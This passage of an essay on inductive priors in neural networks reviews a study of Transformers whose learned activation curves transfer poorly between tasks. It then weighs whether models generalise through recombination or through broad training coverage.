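If priors can come from other tasks, it matters whether different tasks need compatible priors. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied this with small Transformers. They replaced the network's main non-linear functions, such as the activation, with adjustable curves made of straight segments. They first trained several networks that shared the same curves, using one part of a task's data to train the weights and another to train the curves. They then froze the curves, which act as a prior learned from that task, and trained new networks from scratch on the same task or a different one.

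The tuned networks often did much better than standard ones on eight artificial tasks, including addition, copying and checking brackets. They learned addition and nested arithmetic two to three times faster. Few gains carried over to other tasks, except between closely related ones such as addition with the digits in normal and reversed order. Many tuned networks did worse than a standard Transformer on tasks they weren't tuned for.

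For English text and computer code, the gains were small, and curves tuned on one data set worked about equally well on the others. Teney and colleagues infer that standard Transformers are better suited to language than to algorithms, and that there may be no single architecture that is best for everything.

This is good evidence that the best prior differs between tasks. It is weaker evidence that the priors are incompatible, because the researchers tuned each set of curves for one task without rewarding performance on any other. They suggest tuning for several tasks at once as a next step. They also compared accuracy after a fixed number of training steps, so a prior that merely slows learning counts as a bad match. Most of the tests used new inputs of the same kind as in training, so they did not involve a region missing from the training data.

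The copying task is an exception. Training used strings of up to 10 symbols for the weights and up to 15 for the curves, and the test used strings of 16 to 20. The tuned networks copied longer strings more accurately than the untuned version, though far from perfectly. But tuning the prior required strings of 11 to 15 symbols, so some of the lengths missing from the final network's training had already shaped its architecture.

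Two tasks need incompatible priors only if they have the same seen data and different answers elsewhere. For example, the maximum of two bits and the constant 1 differ only on (−1, −1), so they need incompatible priors when that input is missing from training. If the seen data differ, one learner can in principle use a different rule for each task. The meta-trained Transformer does this with invented languages, since its weights stay the same while the study examples determine which rules it applies. A fixed architecture that suits one task better than another is a practical obstacle, but it doesn't rule out a learner that adapts.

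### A habit of recombination, or few gaps left

These successes could reflect either a general habit of combining known parts or training so broad that almost nothing in the test is new. The SCAN results after meta-learning best fit the second explanation, because shuffling the words puts "jump" into the phrases that the original training set lacked. The invented test language is better evidence of a general habit because its rules were new, though they came from the same family as the training rules, with the same kinds of function and similar lengths.

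The experiment with digit strings fits neither explanation well. Extra functions of the same kind helped less than the more distant ones with a single answer, though they should have helped at least as much if coverage were all that mattered. The model also started guessing when the length changed, which it shouldn't have done if it had a general habit of deriving answers. More plausibly, training produces reusable procedures, but whether the model uses them depends on how much the new problem resembles the ones where they earned a reward.

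A cleaner test would keep the basic operations fixed and vary how many of their combinations occur in training, as the experiments on coloured shapes did. For a large pretrained model, experimenters would also need to control the pretraining text, because a function that never occurs in the reinforcement learning may still closely resemble functions in the pretraining code.
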